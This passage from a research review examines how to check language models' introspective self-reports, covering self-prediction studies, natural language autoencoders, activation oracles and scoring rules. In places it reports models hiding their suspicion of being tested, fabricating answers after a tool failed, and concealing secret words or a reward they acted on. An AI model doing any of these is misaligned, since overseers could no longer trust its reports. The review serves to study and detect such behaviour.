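Evaluators often ask a model the same question many times and trust the answer that recurs. But a default guess can recur as often as a grounded claim, as Qwen's "apple" did. Suppose a researcher samples 100 reports with "ocean" planted and another 100 with "bread" planted.

| Concept named | Ocean planted | Bread planted |
|---|---|---|
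| Apple | 80 | 80 |
| Ocean | 15 | 1 |
| Anything else | 5 | 19 |

"Apple" is always the most common answer, but it gives no information about which concept is present. "Ocean" is a rare answer, but it is correct 15 times out of 16 if the two concepts are equally likely. An evaluator who kept only the most common answer would discard the grounded claims and keep the invented ones. At temperature 0 the check is even less informative, because the model would repeat the same answer whether it was grounded or invented.

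Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts of their own behaviour were consistent but inaccurate. Each model's forecasts agreed well between the two halves of the samples, so random variation could not explain why they were so inaccurate. For instance, Llama-3.3-70B estimated that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time in every exam subject, although its actual rate varied by subject.

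If a model in a fixed state calls itself calm in one sample and agitated in the next, at least one claim is inaccurate. The contradiction does not show which one, nor does it prove that either is invented, because a grounded report can be noisy. For most injected concepts, Gemma-3-27B detected the concept on some trials and missed it on others, yet its detections depended on the injections. The contradiction does show that the state alone does not determine the answer. Agreement is evidence only that something stable produced the answer, which might be the state, the wording of the question or a habit from training.

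### The outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies

Different reporters may also agree because they draw on the same habits. Nisbett and Wilson used this idea to test whether people know the causes of their own behaviour. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

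Nisbett and Wilson then asked outsiders which word pairs would affect which answers. The outsiders' guesses matched the effects the students believed in, but not the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common theories about why people do things, and that the students had not observed the causes of their answers.

They found the same pattern in earlier work by Latané and Darley, who showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who had only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

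These matches are persuasive because both groups were wrong, so the truth can't explain their agreement and they probably share a source. *Strangers to Themselves* made a similar comparison and found that models' forecasts about themselves fit other models nearly as well.

Psychologists disputed the inference early on. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that similarity between observers' and subjects' answers is a confounded test of access, and that the subjects' answers may reflect what the experiment seemed to demand of them. Later evidence shows that the result does not hold for every kind of decision. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. On average, the reported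 weights correlated with those implied by the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films.

Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accurate guesses about the weights, but they were less accurate than that person. Morris and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection. However, the observers also lacked the person's existing knowledge of their own preferences. Someone who has always hated traffic knows this before the experiment starts, so the advantage is evidence of private information, but not necessarily of observing the choice as it happened.

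### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison between language models. They asked a model about its answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether the next number it gave would be even or what the second letter of its reply would be, without letting it write the answer first. They fine-tuned the model on 30,000 correct predictions about itself, then tested it on new kinds of prompts. They also fine-tuned a second model, the outside observer, on the same number of examples about the first.

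Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

The training examples gave only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models' predictions also reflected how likely their other answers were. On one task, Llama's predictions of its own probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the outsider's predictions.

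In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the model's behaviour after it had learned to predict that behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often.

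The advantage was limited to simple cases. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user's doubts. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

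Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*. A model asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract "u" in later ones. This would explain the failures with long answers, since a model cannot compose a whole review before it writes the first word.

Singh and colleagues object that self-simulation is not introspection in their sense, because the model runs its normal computation on the prompt and extracts a property of the result, which requires no representation of its own states. Lindsey similarly thinks such results show that models are better at modelling themselves, because they can access their own learned abstractions, but do not show that they are aware of their own processing.

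A claim produced by self-simulation is still grounded, because it depends on the computation that would produce the answer. But it describes what the model would do, not a state it was already in. Anyone who can query the model can also run the prompt and look at the second letter of the answer, so the claim would probably fail the test of privileged access that Song and colleagues propose.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

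The comparison may also have been unfair to the outsider, because a model tends to predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and Llama is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models predict themselves better than this similarity would explain. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and no extra training.

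The researchers first measured each model's preference between two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. For sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives the whole sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better and calculated its preference from the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-twin.

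Models' stated preferences matched the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but being the same model gave no further advantage. A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences about as well as they matched those of versions that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers then asked the models which of two words better continued a text, using Wikipedia, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The result was the same, even on the nonsense and random texts, where there was no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

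This is strong evidence against a general ability to report one's own word probabilities, though the grammar experiment was not very sensitive. In that experiment, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a model, so a small advantage would have been hard to detect. Song and colleagues also note that larger closed models might do better and that Binder's models had special training.

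Later studies have found evidence on both sides. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how a model's answers would change under altered prompts. Each model learned to judge claims about itself and about the other, and each did as well on the other model as that model did on itself. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its decisions more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. This held for every model family they tested, including one that does not write out its reasoning before answering. However, the substitute explanations always came from another family, so similarity within a family could account for some of the benefit. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

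It would help to repeat Binder's experiment with two models from the same developer that differ only in their random starting point, training each to predict itself and the other. If the models no longer had an advantage in predicting themselves, similarity between the predicting model and its target would be enough to explain the original advantage. If the advantage remained, each model would have to be using something particular to its own network.

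### Classifiers that see only the input

Simple classifiers can also serve as outside observers. Singh and colleagues used them to re-examine a task in which a model seemed to read its own activations. In the original version, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the model's activations along a chosen direction. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's activations, correct answers looked like evidence that it could access them.

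Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the words' embeddings, the vectors that enter the network's first layer. Given the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model. The sentences described everyday acts, some morally wrong, and the activations varied with properties of the text that the classifier could also detect.

They got a similar result for a task that supposedly tested whether a model could report the strength of its beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a fact with contradicting evidence, such as a text saying that France's capital is Rome, and asked them to predict which of three groups their internal belief strength fell into. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about its belief in the true answer. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of the two names, here "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. This shows that the names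 contain enough information to do the task. It does not show that the classifier was a better learner, because it had learned from far more examples than the 30 in the model's prompt.

### Unnecessary access and absent access

An outsider's success makes a correct report much weaker evidence of access, but it does not show that the reporter lacks access. Someone who knows that a colleague has skipped lunch can guess that she is hungry. Her saying "I'm hungry" at three o'clock is then poor evidence that she can feel her hunger, because she could have made the same inference, but she may still feel it. Similarly, if a model with access and a model without it would both be right 90% of the time, an accuracy of 90% is not evidence for or against access. Singh and colleagues accept this limit and conclude only that the tasks did not *require* privileged access.

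To find out whether a model lacks access to its internal state, a researcher has to find cases where the outside clue doesn't match that state, such as a day when the colleague skips lunch but is not hungry. Singh and colleagues did this for the sentence task by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the direction. The new direction still gave every sentence a definite value but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

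That failure is better evidence that the network lacks access than the classifier's success is, but only for the directions tested. Gemma-3-27B nearly always detected "garlic" and never detected "silk", so a network that cannot read an arbitrary direction may still read others.

An observer comparison also needs behaviour that differs between models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own with

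1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.04 for exam performance, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly beat an outsider there. On tests of whether AI agents follow company policies, it was about 0.97, which leaves plenty of room for self-knowledge to show.

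The models showed little self-knowledge. When they saw the exact test items, their forecasts about themselves had a correlation of 0.11 with their behaviour on the policy tests, compared with −0.09 for their forecasts about AI agents in general. Other models' forecasts about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better than its own forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.24, so the gap between the first two figures is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The models saw only the opening of each task, so they may have failed partly because long interactions are hard to forecast, even for a model that knows its own tendencies.

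## Checking a report against activations decoded into text

Researchers who have a model's activations can use a second model to turn them into text, then compare that text with the self-report. This is a more direct check than testing for consistency or comparing the report with an outsider's guesses. Unlike a probe, which can only look for a property someone chose in advance, the second model can produce text about anything. Suppose a model reports that something about the ocean is active in its processing, and the decoded text also mentions the ocean. The match doesn't settle whether the report is accurate, because a language model wrote the decoded text too, and most of the specific claims in such text fail when researchers check them.

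### How a natural language autoencoder learns

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the main method of this kind. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of models that both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word's vector and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone.

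For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several explanations. An explanation z earns the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt and both vectors have length 1. A perfect reconstruction earns 0 and anything worse earns a negative number. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that earn high rewards, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from whatever the verbalizer currently writes. Researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if they are perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

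The reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first fine-tuned both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had read the text leading up to each activation and described what a model reading it must be "thinking about". The verbalizer therefore learned to write another model's guesses before it earned any reward for reconstruction. A penalty for drifting too far from this starting point helps keep the text readable.

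### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the source text is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification questions, and questions about the words just before or after the activation. Unlike NLA training, this training rewards correct answers directly, but it only covers questions whose answers researchers already know.

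Oracles can find information that a model does not disclose. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Most of its answers were wrong, but it rarely declined to answer because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

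The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names. The researchers give more weight to an NLA's unprompted text, because the verbalizer has no question to build a plausible answer around. The same problem arises in checking a self-report, since asking an oracle whether the model feels calm invites the same stock answers as asking the model.

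### Informative text with mostly unsupported claims

The most detailed evaluation of NLAs is by Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They tested separately how much a reader can learn from an explanation and whether its claims are right. For the first test, a judge model saw only the explanation and answered questions about 12 properties of the source (the text the target had been reading), such as its topic, its tense and whether a certain name appeared. The judge also had to pick the true continuation of the source from ten candidates.

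For the second test, the judge saw both the explanation and the source. It split the explanation into claims and labelled each as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the source. Lek and colleagues call the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported the *assertion risk*. The table shows their results for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released.

| Target model | Questions about the source | True continuation | Assertion risk |
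|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One example shows how both sets of figures can be so high. The source said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation for Qwen conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, which would be enough to pick out the right continuation. But it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, though the last two surnames share several letters with "Grizzell". The invented names therefore seem to contain a trace of the real one, but a reader can't separate it from the rest.

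Claims about a text's theme tend to be more reliable than claims about its details. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about the theme held up, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims that gave some other detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading explanations for their themes and checking anything important by another method.

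### Support in the text and truth about the computation

The assertion risk measures whether claims agree with the source text, which can differ from whether they agree with the target's computation. Suppose a researcher plants "ocean" in a model's activations while it reads about tax law. An explanation that mentions the ocean would be right about the activations, but a judge who saw only the tax text would call the claim unsupported. A claim can also match the text when the activation doesn't contain that detail, because the verbalizer guessed it from the topic. The 76% to 93% is therefore not the share of claims that are false about the model's state. Nobody has measured that share, although an evaluator of self-reports needs claims about the model's state.

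Researchers have to intervene to test claims about the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". At the line break, the explanation kept mentioning a rabbit, which suggested the model had already chosen its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

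In a second experiment, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to make even numbers "penalized" and steered the model with the difference between the edited and original versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not simply push the model to say a word the researchers had written into the explanation.

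In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the state in the second experiment affects the choice. But they point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and the steering would have the same effect in each case. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the state concerns the reward for even numbers than that the model believes even numbers are rewarded.

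### Why better reconstruction can bring more invention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Training might be expected to lower it, since a false description should make the activation harder to rebuild. Deleting a true claim from an explanation did hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three open models, the rate of false claims rose. They combined assertion risk and the number of writing defects into an index, which correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 in the three models. The explanations also became more informative during this training.

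The reward can favour a specific false claim related to the text over a vague true one, because it measures the distance between the real and rebuilt activations. For vectors of length 1, it equals 2 cos θ − 2, where θ is the angle between them. Suppose the true phrase "a man's real name" gives a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.80, and the false phrase "his real name is Scott Gellell" gives one with a cosine of 0.85. The rewards are −0.40 and −0.30, so training favours the false name. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

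Zhang and Turner tested how much the reward depends on the summaries being true. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another using initial summaries that Claude wrote under instructions to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the normal autoencoder explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%. A judge found 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and 0.7% of the other's.

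They suggest two explanations. A few true fragments may supply most of the information the reconstructor needs, since even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that last word, still explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way, which would let the reconstructor learn what each kind of falsehood indicates.

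Reinforcement learning does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. In another of Zhang and Turner's experiments, every initial summary ended with the opinion that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped including that sentence within 100 training steps, presumably because it was identical for every activation and took up some of the limited tokens. A false name that varies with the text can remain after the same training.

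Šekrst and Geld extend the argument to claims about what a state does. They imagine an explanation that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a false account would make the reconstruction only slightly worse, as long as the new wording led to a similar vector. Self-reports consist largely of claims like the second part, and nobody has tested how such claims affect reconstruction.

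### One false claim among many

An evaluator could use an autoencoder to check a self-report from another source if the autoencoder could at least rank a true description above a false one. Denamganaï (2026) tested this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test treated the autoencoder's explanation of one activation from each of 40 conversations as the true account. Another model then changed one, two or four claims in each explanation, leaving at least 96% of the wording intact. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright".

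He scored each account by running it through the reconstructor and measuring how close the result came to the real activation. The test is generous because a human reader never sees the activation and because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer.

The true account scored better than accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than the altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the altered version had a single false claim, the true account scored better 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and an account of a different activation by almost 24. The score therefore depended far more on wording than on truth. It can be used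 to confirm that a text belongs to a certain activation, but it is close to useless for checking one claim within the text.

The result may overstate the problem, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in explanations from the released Qwen autoencoder had no support in the source. Many of the altered versions may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer the original. A better test would change only claims that the conversation confirms. Denamganaï also tested only one autoencoder and only claims about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it.

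### Attempts to reduce false claims

A decoder can fail by being vague as well as by inventing details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names the date and host of the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards. A decoder might write only that an award ceremony took place, or it might name the wrong host. The paper proposes training decoders on preferences between descriptions to reduce both errors.

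Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found this trade-off in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* when they trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B. They added a second reward from a judge model that read the source and scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the text became vaguer. For a notice about a university's Korean programme, the autoencoder trained without the reward invented a student group at Berkeley and a club at Loyola, while the one trained with it described an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving Korean language or culture.

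The researchers then tried adding the accuracy reward only for a final 50 steps, after 500 steps of normal training. Accuracy improved substantially with little extra vagueness. The one clear drawback, a serious one for checking self-reports, was that the autoencoder became less likely to mention an injected concept. This may be because the judge compared explanations with the text, so the verbalizer learned to leave out anything the text did not support, including injected concepts.

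Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. The ordinary reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the options, but left and right still average to zero, so it gets no reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise, which "horizontal" helps it do. Assertion risk was between 61% and 73% in three models, compared with 78% to 84% for the ordinary method under the same conditions. The explanations stayed about as informative, but most of their claims still lacked support.

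### What decoders add in audits

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether decoded text reveals things that a model's own answers do not. In one test, Qwen3-8B guessed facts about a writer, such as age, native language or historical period. It guessed more accurately from an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than from the original document, under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. A model's activations may therefore contain the right answer about something it has read even when the model gives a wrong one.

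In another test, Qwen had to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it made up an answer without admitting it. Explanations of activations from the made-up passage sometimes used phrases such as "mock license records". Explanations from honest transcripts suggested fabrication only about 1% of the time. The results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method, but because false alarms were rare, an explanation that suggests fabrication is informative.

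Decoders were worse at revealing why a model gave an answer. Qwen answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. A judge had to tell from the decoded text whether the square had caused Qwen's error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the new methods helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a decoder cannot settle whether a claim such as "the hint changed my answer" is true, but asking the question again without the hint can.

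Longer training did not always help. Scores for identifying a text's historical period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer rose early and then fell, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving.

### When agreement with a self-report is evidence

Suppose a self-report and a decoder both make a claim, and that each makes it 60% of the time when the state is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. If the state is present in half of all cases, the self-report alone is right 75% of the time. If the two make their errors independently, then both making the claim raises this to

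0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 90%.

But if they always make the same errors, the decoder repeats the report and the figure stays at 75%. So the value of agreement depends on whether the decoder would have made the claim anyway.

The self-report and the decoded text are likely to share errors. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, with the same tendencies. If the target outputs "apple" whenever it has to guess, its copy may do the same. Even a decoder that didn't start as a copy of the target has learned from similar human writing about minds and machines.

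Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that decoders sometimes answer from their own knowledge. They tested two earlier kinds of decoder with models of 8 billion parameters. On questions about ordinary facts, such as a country's currency, a copy of Llama that saw only the text did as well as a trained decoder that read the activations, with both averaging 64%. They then taught the target model made-up facts about fictional people, and decoders that had not learned these facts got none of them right. When they taught the facts to the trained decoder instead, it gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the topic, even though the target's activations could not have contained them. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each topic had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful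 decoder would not have given them.

Karvonen and colleagues' broadly trained oracles did better. In a similar test with randomly assigned facts, the oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the information that only the target model had, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. A decoder can therefore report information that it doesn't already contain, although most of the answers in this test were wrong.

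Using a decoder from another model family might make shared errors less likely, but that decoder may be unable to read the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered 0% to 20% of the questions correctly, while a decoder built from Llama answered 41% to 84% correctly. Singh and colleagues point out that a model has an advantage in reading its own activations because it already works in the same representation space, so the advantage is not evidence of introspection.

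Agreement is also worthless if the decoder is only recovering the report's own words, so the activation should come from before the model starts its answer. Li and colleagues could often recover the input text from a model's activations. If a researcher decodes an activation from just after the model has written "calm", the decoder may output "calm" because the activation encodes the word just written. As a control, a researcher can write the same report for the model when nothing has been planted, and check whether the decoded text still matches it.

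Agreement between the report and the decoded text is the strongest evidence of grounding when neither the text the model is reading nor its common habits would suggest the claim, and when the claim changes in both the report and the decoded text as the model's state changes. For example, both might mention the ocean while the model reads about tax law, then mention a volcano after a researcher switches the vector added to the model's activations. Sham trials would show how often the two agree when no vector is added.

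Disagreement between a model's report and its decoded activations is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA, which decodes activations into text, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. They also found signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the tests more realistic tended to reduce the signs, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing raised or lowered them as expected. But on a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA showed it. Even the NLA's explanations for tokens next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. So when a decoder's explanations omit something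 the model reported, that is poor evidence that the model invented it.

These decoders can't check some elaborations. NLAs and activation oracles both rescale activations to a standard length before reading them, so if "overly intense" refers to the size of an activation, the decoder never receives that information. A stronger injection also changes the activation's direction, however, and the decoder might detect that change. A decoder could write "calm and spacious", but the match with the report might show only that two language models describe inner states in the same way.

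Šekrst and Geld identify a problem with all of these uses. Researchers need a decoder most for hidden goals and unspoken beliefs, where they have nothing to check it against. They can verify it when they already know the state, as they do after planting a concept, but then they hardly need it. Planted concepts can still show how often a decoder misses a state or invents one. But researchers can only assume that those rates carry over to states nobody planted, and the assumption is weakest for the claims that differ most from naming a concept.

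## How to score a report that is part grounded and part invented

Planted concepts, circuit tracing and decoders give evidence about individual claims, but an evaluator usually has to summarise many reports in a few numbers. The scoring rule can affect those numbers as much as the model does.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 injection trials, each with a planted concept, and 100 sham trials. She uses ten concepts, one of which is "apple", and plants each ten times. The model claims to detect a thought on 40 injection trials (hits) and two sham trials (false alarms). Each time, it also names one of the ten concepts, and the name is right on 12 of the 40 hits.

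### Four scoring rules for the same answers

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the answer is coherent and claims a detection before naming the right concept. This model would score 12%. The rule is hard to pass by luck, which suits his aim of showing that models sometimes have introspective awareness. But it treats all failures alike, whether the model denied noticing anything, named the wrong concept or wrote nonsense. A model would also score 12% if it detected only 12 thoughts and named them all correctly, or if it detected 90 and named 12 correctly.

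To compare models, Lindsey subtracts the false-positive rate from the success rate, which gives 10 percentage points here. But a success requires the right name, while a false positive requires only a claim of detection. If the model had given 20 false alarms, its net score would have been −8, even though it would have claimed detection twice as often with an injection as without one. None of the base models he tested had a net score above zero, but that alone doesn't show that they detected nothing.

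A joint score can also fall for different reasons. For their joint score, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues required Gemma-3-27B to detect the injection, name the concept and not list it as something it saw. When they showed the model an unrelated object and injected at layer 37, the score fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, largely because the model detected fewer injections. When they injected at layer 33 with an object in view, the model detected 45% of injections but correctly reported both the object and the thought on only 9% of trials. They therefore report detection alongside the joint score.

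Lederman and Mahowald score detection first, then label the name in each detection as correct, wrong or vague. The invented model would have a detection rate of 40%, with 12 correct names, 28 wrong ones and no vague ones. Keeping the wrong names allowed them to notice "apple". However, the "correct" label does not distinguish a name that depends on the planted concept from a stock answer that happens to match it. Their rates also leave out incoherent answers. For Llama, they allowed steering strengths that left as few as 5% of answers coherent at some layers. A detection rate of 30% at such a layer could mean detection on 1.5% of all trials.

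In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues report four rates:

- detection: P(detect | injection)
- false positives: P(detect | no injection)
- introspection: P(detect and identify | injection)
- forced identification: P(identify | answer started for the model, injection)

The first three would be 40%, 2% and 12%. The fourth needs separate trials in which the evaluator writes the claim of detection for the model. These trials can reveal names that the model wouldn't give if it answered "no" by default, though the injection itself may make the model produce the name.

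Ferrara's OWMI asks whether the computation changed, how confident the model is, where the change occurred, what kind of change it was and what it removed. Ferrara scores each family of questions separately and does not combine the scores, because nothing in the data shows how much weight each should get. This avoids a misleading total, but the separate scores can leave large gaps. When asked which layer had changed, models declined to name one on 967 of 1,184 intervention trials and gave a number on only 88. Ferrara could not score the last question, because setting activations to zero does not insert a concept that the model could name. Separate questions also miss anything a model would have added in a free description, including most elaborations.

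| Rule | Result for the invented model | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's joint success | 12% | The 28 detections with a wrong name |
| Lindsey's net score | 10 points | Whether detection alone beats the sham trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald's labels | 40% detection; 12 correct, 28 wrong, 0 vague | Which correct names are stock answers |
| Macar and colleagues' rates | 40%, 2% and 12%, plus forced naming | Whether the injection supplied the forced name |
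| OWMI's question families | Separate scores for detection, naming and so on | Claims that no question asks for |

None of these rules is wrong for its purpose. Separate rates are more useful than a joint score to an evaluator who has to decide which parts of a report to believe, because she can calculate the joint score from the counts but not the other way around.

### What d′ measures

In the invented test, the hit rate H is 40% and the false-positive rate F is 2%, so the measure of discrimination that Ferrara used is

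d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.40) − z(0.02) = −0.25 − (−2.05) = 1.80.

The calculation assumes that each trial produces an internal signal drawn from a normal distribution, and that the model claims a detection whenever the signal exceeds a cutoff. An injection raises the average signal by d′ standard deviations. A more cautious model has a higher cutoff, which lowers both H and F but leaves d′ the same.

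The d′ estimate of 1.80 is imprecise. With two false alarms in 100 sham trials, the 95% interval for the true false-positive rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. If the hit rate is held at 40%, d′ could range from about 1.2 to 2.3.

A false-alarm rate of zero causes a different problem, because z(0) is infinite. A common fix, which Ferrara uses, is to replace the zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. With no false alarms in 100 sham trials, F becomes 0.5% and d′ becomes 2.32. With none in 1,000, F becomes 0.05% and d′ becomes 3.04. The second d′ is higher only because the evaluator ran more trials.

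In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusals from Gemma-3-27B's activations. At a fairly low injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that refusal training suppresses true detections. After the removal, d′, which measures how well the model tells injections from shams, is about 1.81. Its value before the removal depends on the true false-positive rate behind the observed 0%. It would be 1.34 if that rate was 0.5%, or 2.05 if it was 0.05%. These results therefore show that the model became much more willing to report a thought, but not whether it became better at telling injections from shams.

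In small samples, d′ can also overstate the practical difference. In OWMI's test of eight models, Gemma-2-9B had a d′ of 0.531 from 88 pairs of trials, but its AUROC was 0.511, barely above chance. When the hit rate or false-alarm rate is close to 0% or 100%, a few answers and the correction for zeros can change d′ a lot, so evaluators should publish the counts alongside d′.

### How many of the names are lucky

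The 12 correct names make up 30% of the model's 40 detections. To judge that figure, the evaluator needs to know how many names a model with no information about the concept would get right.

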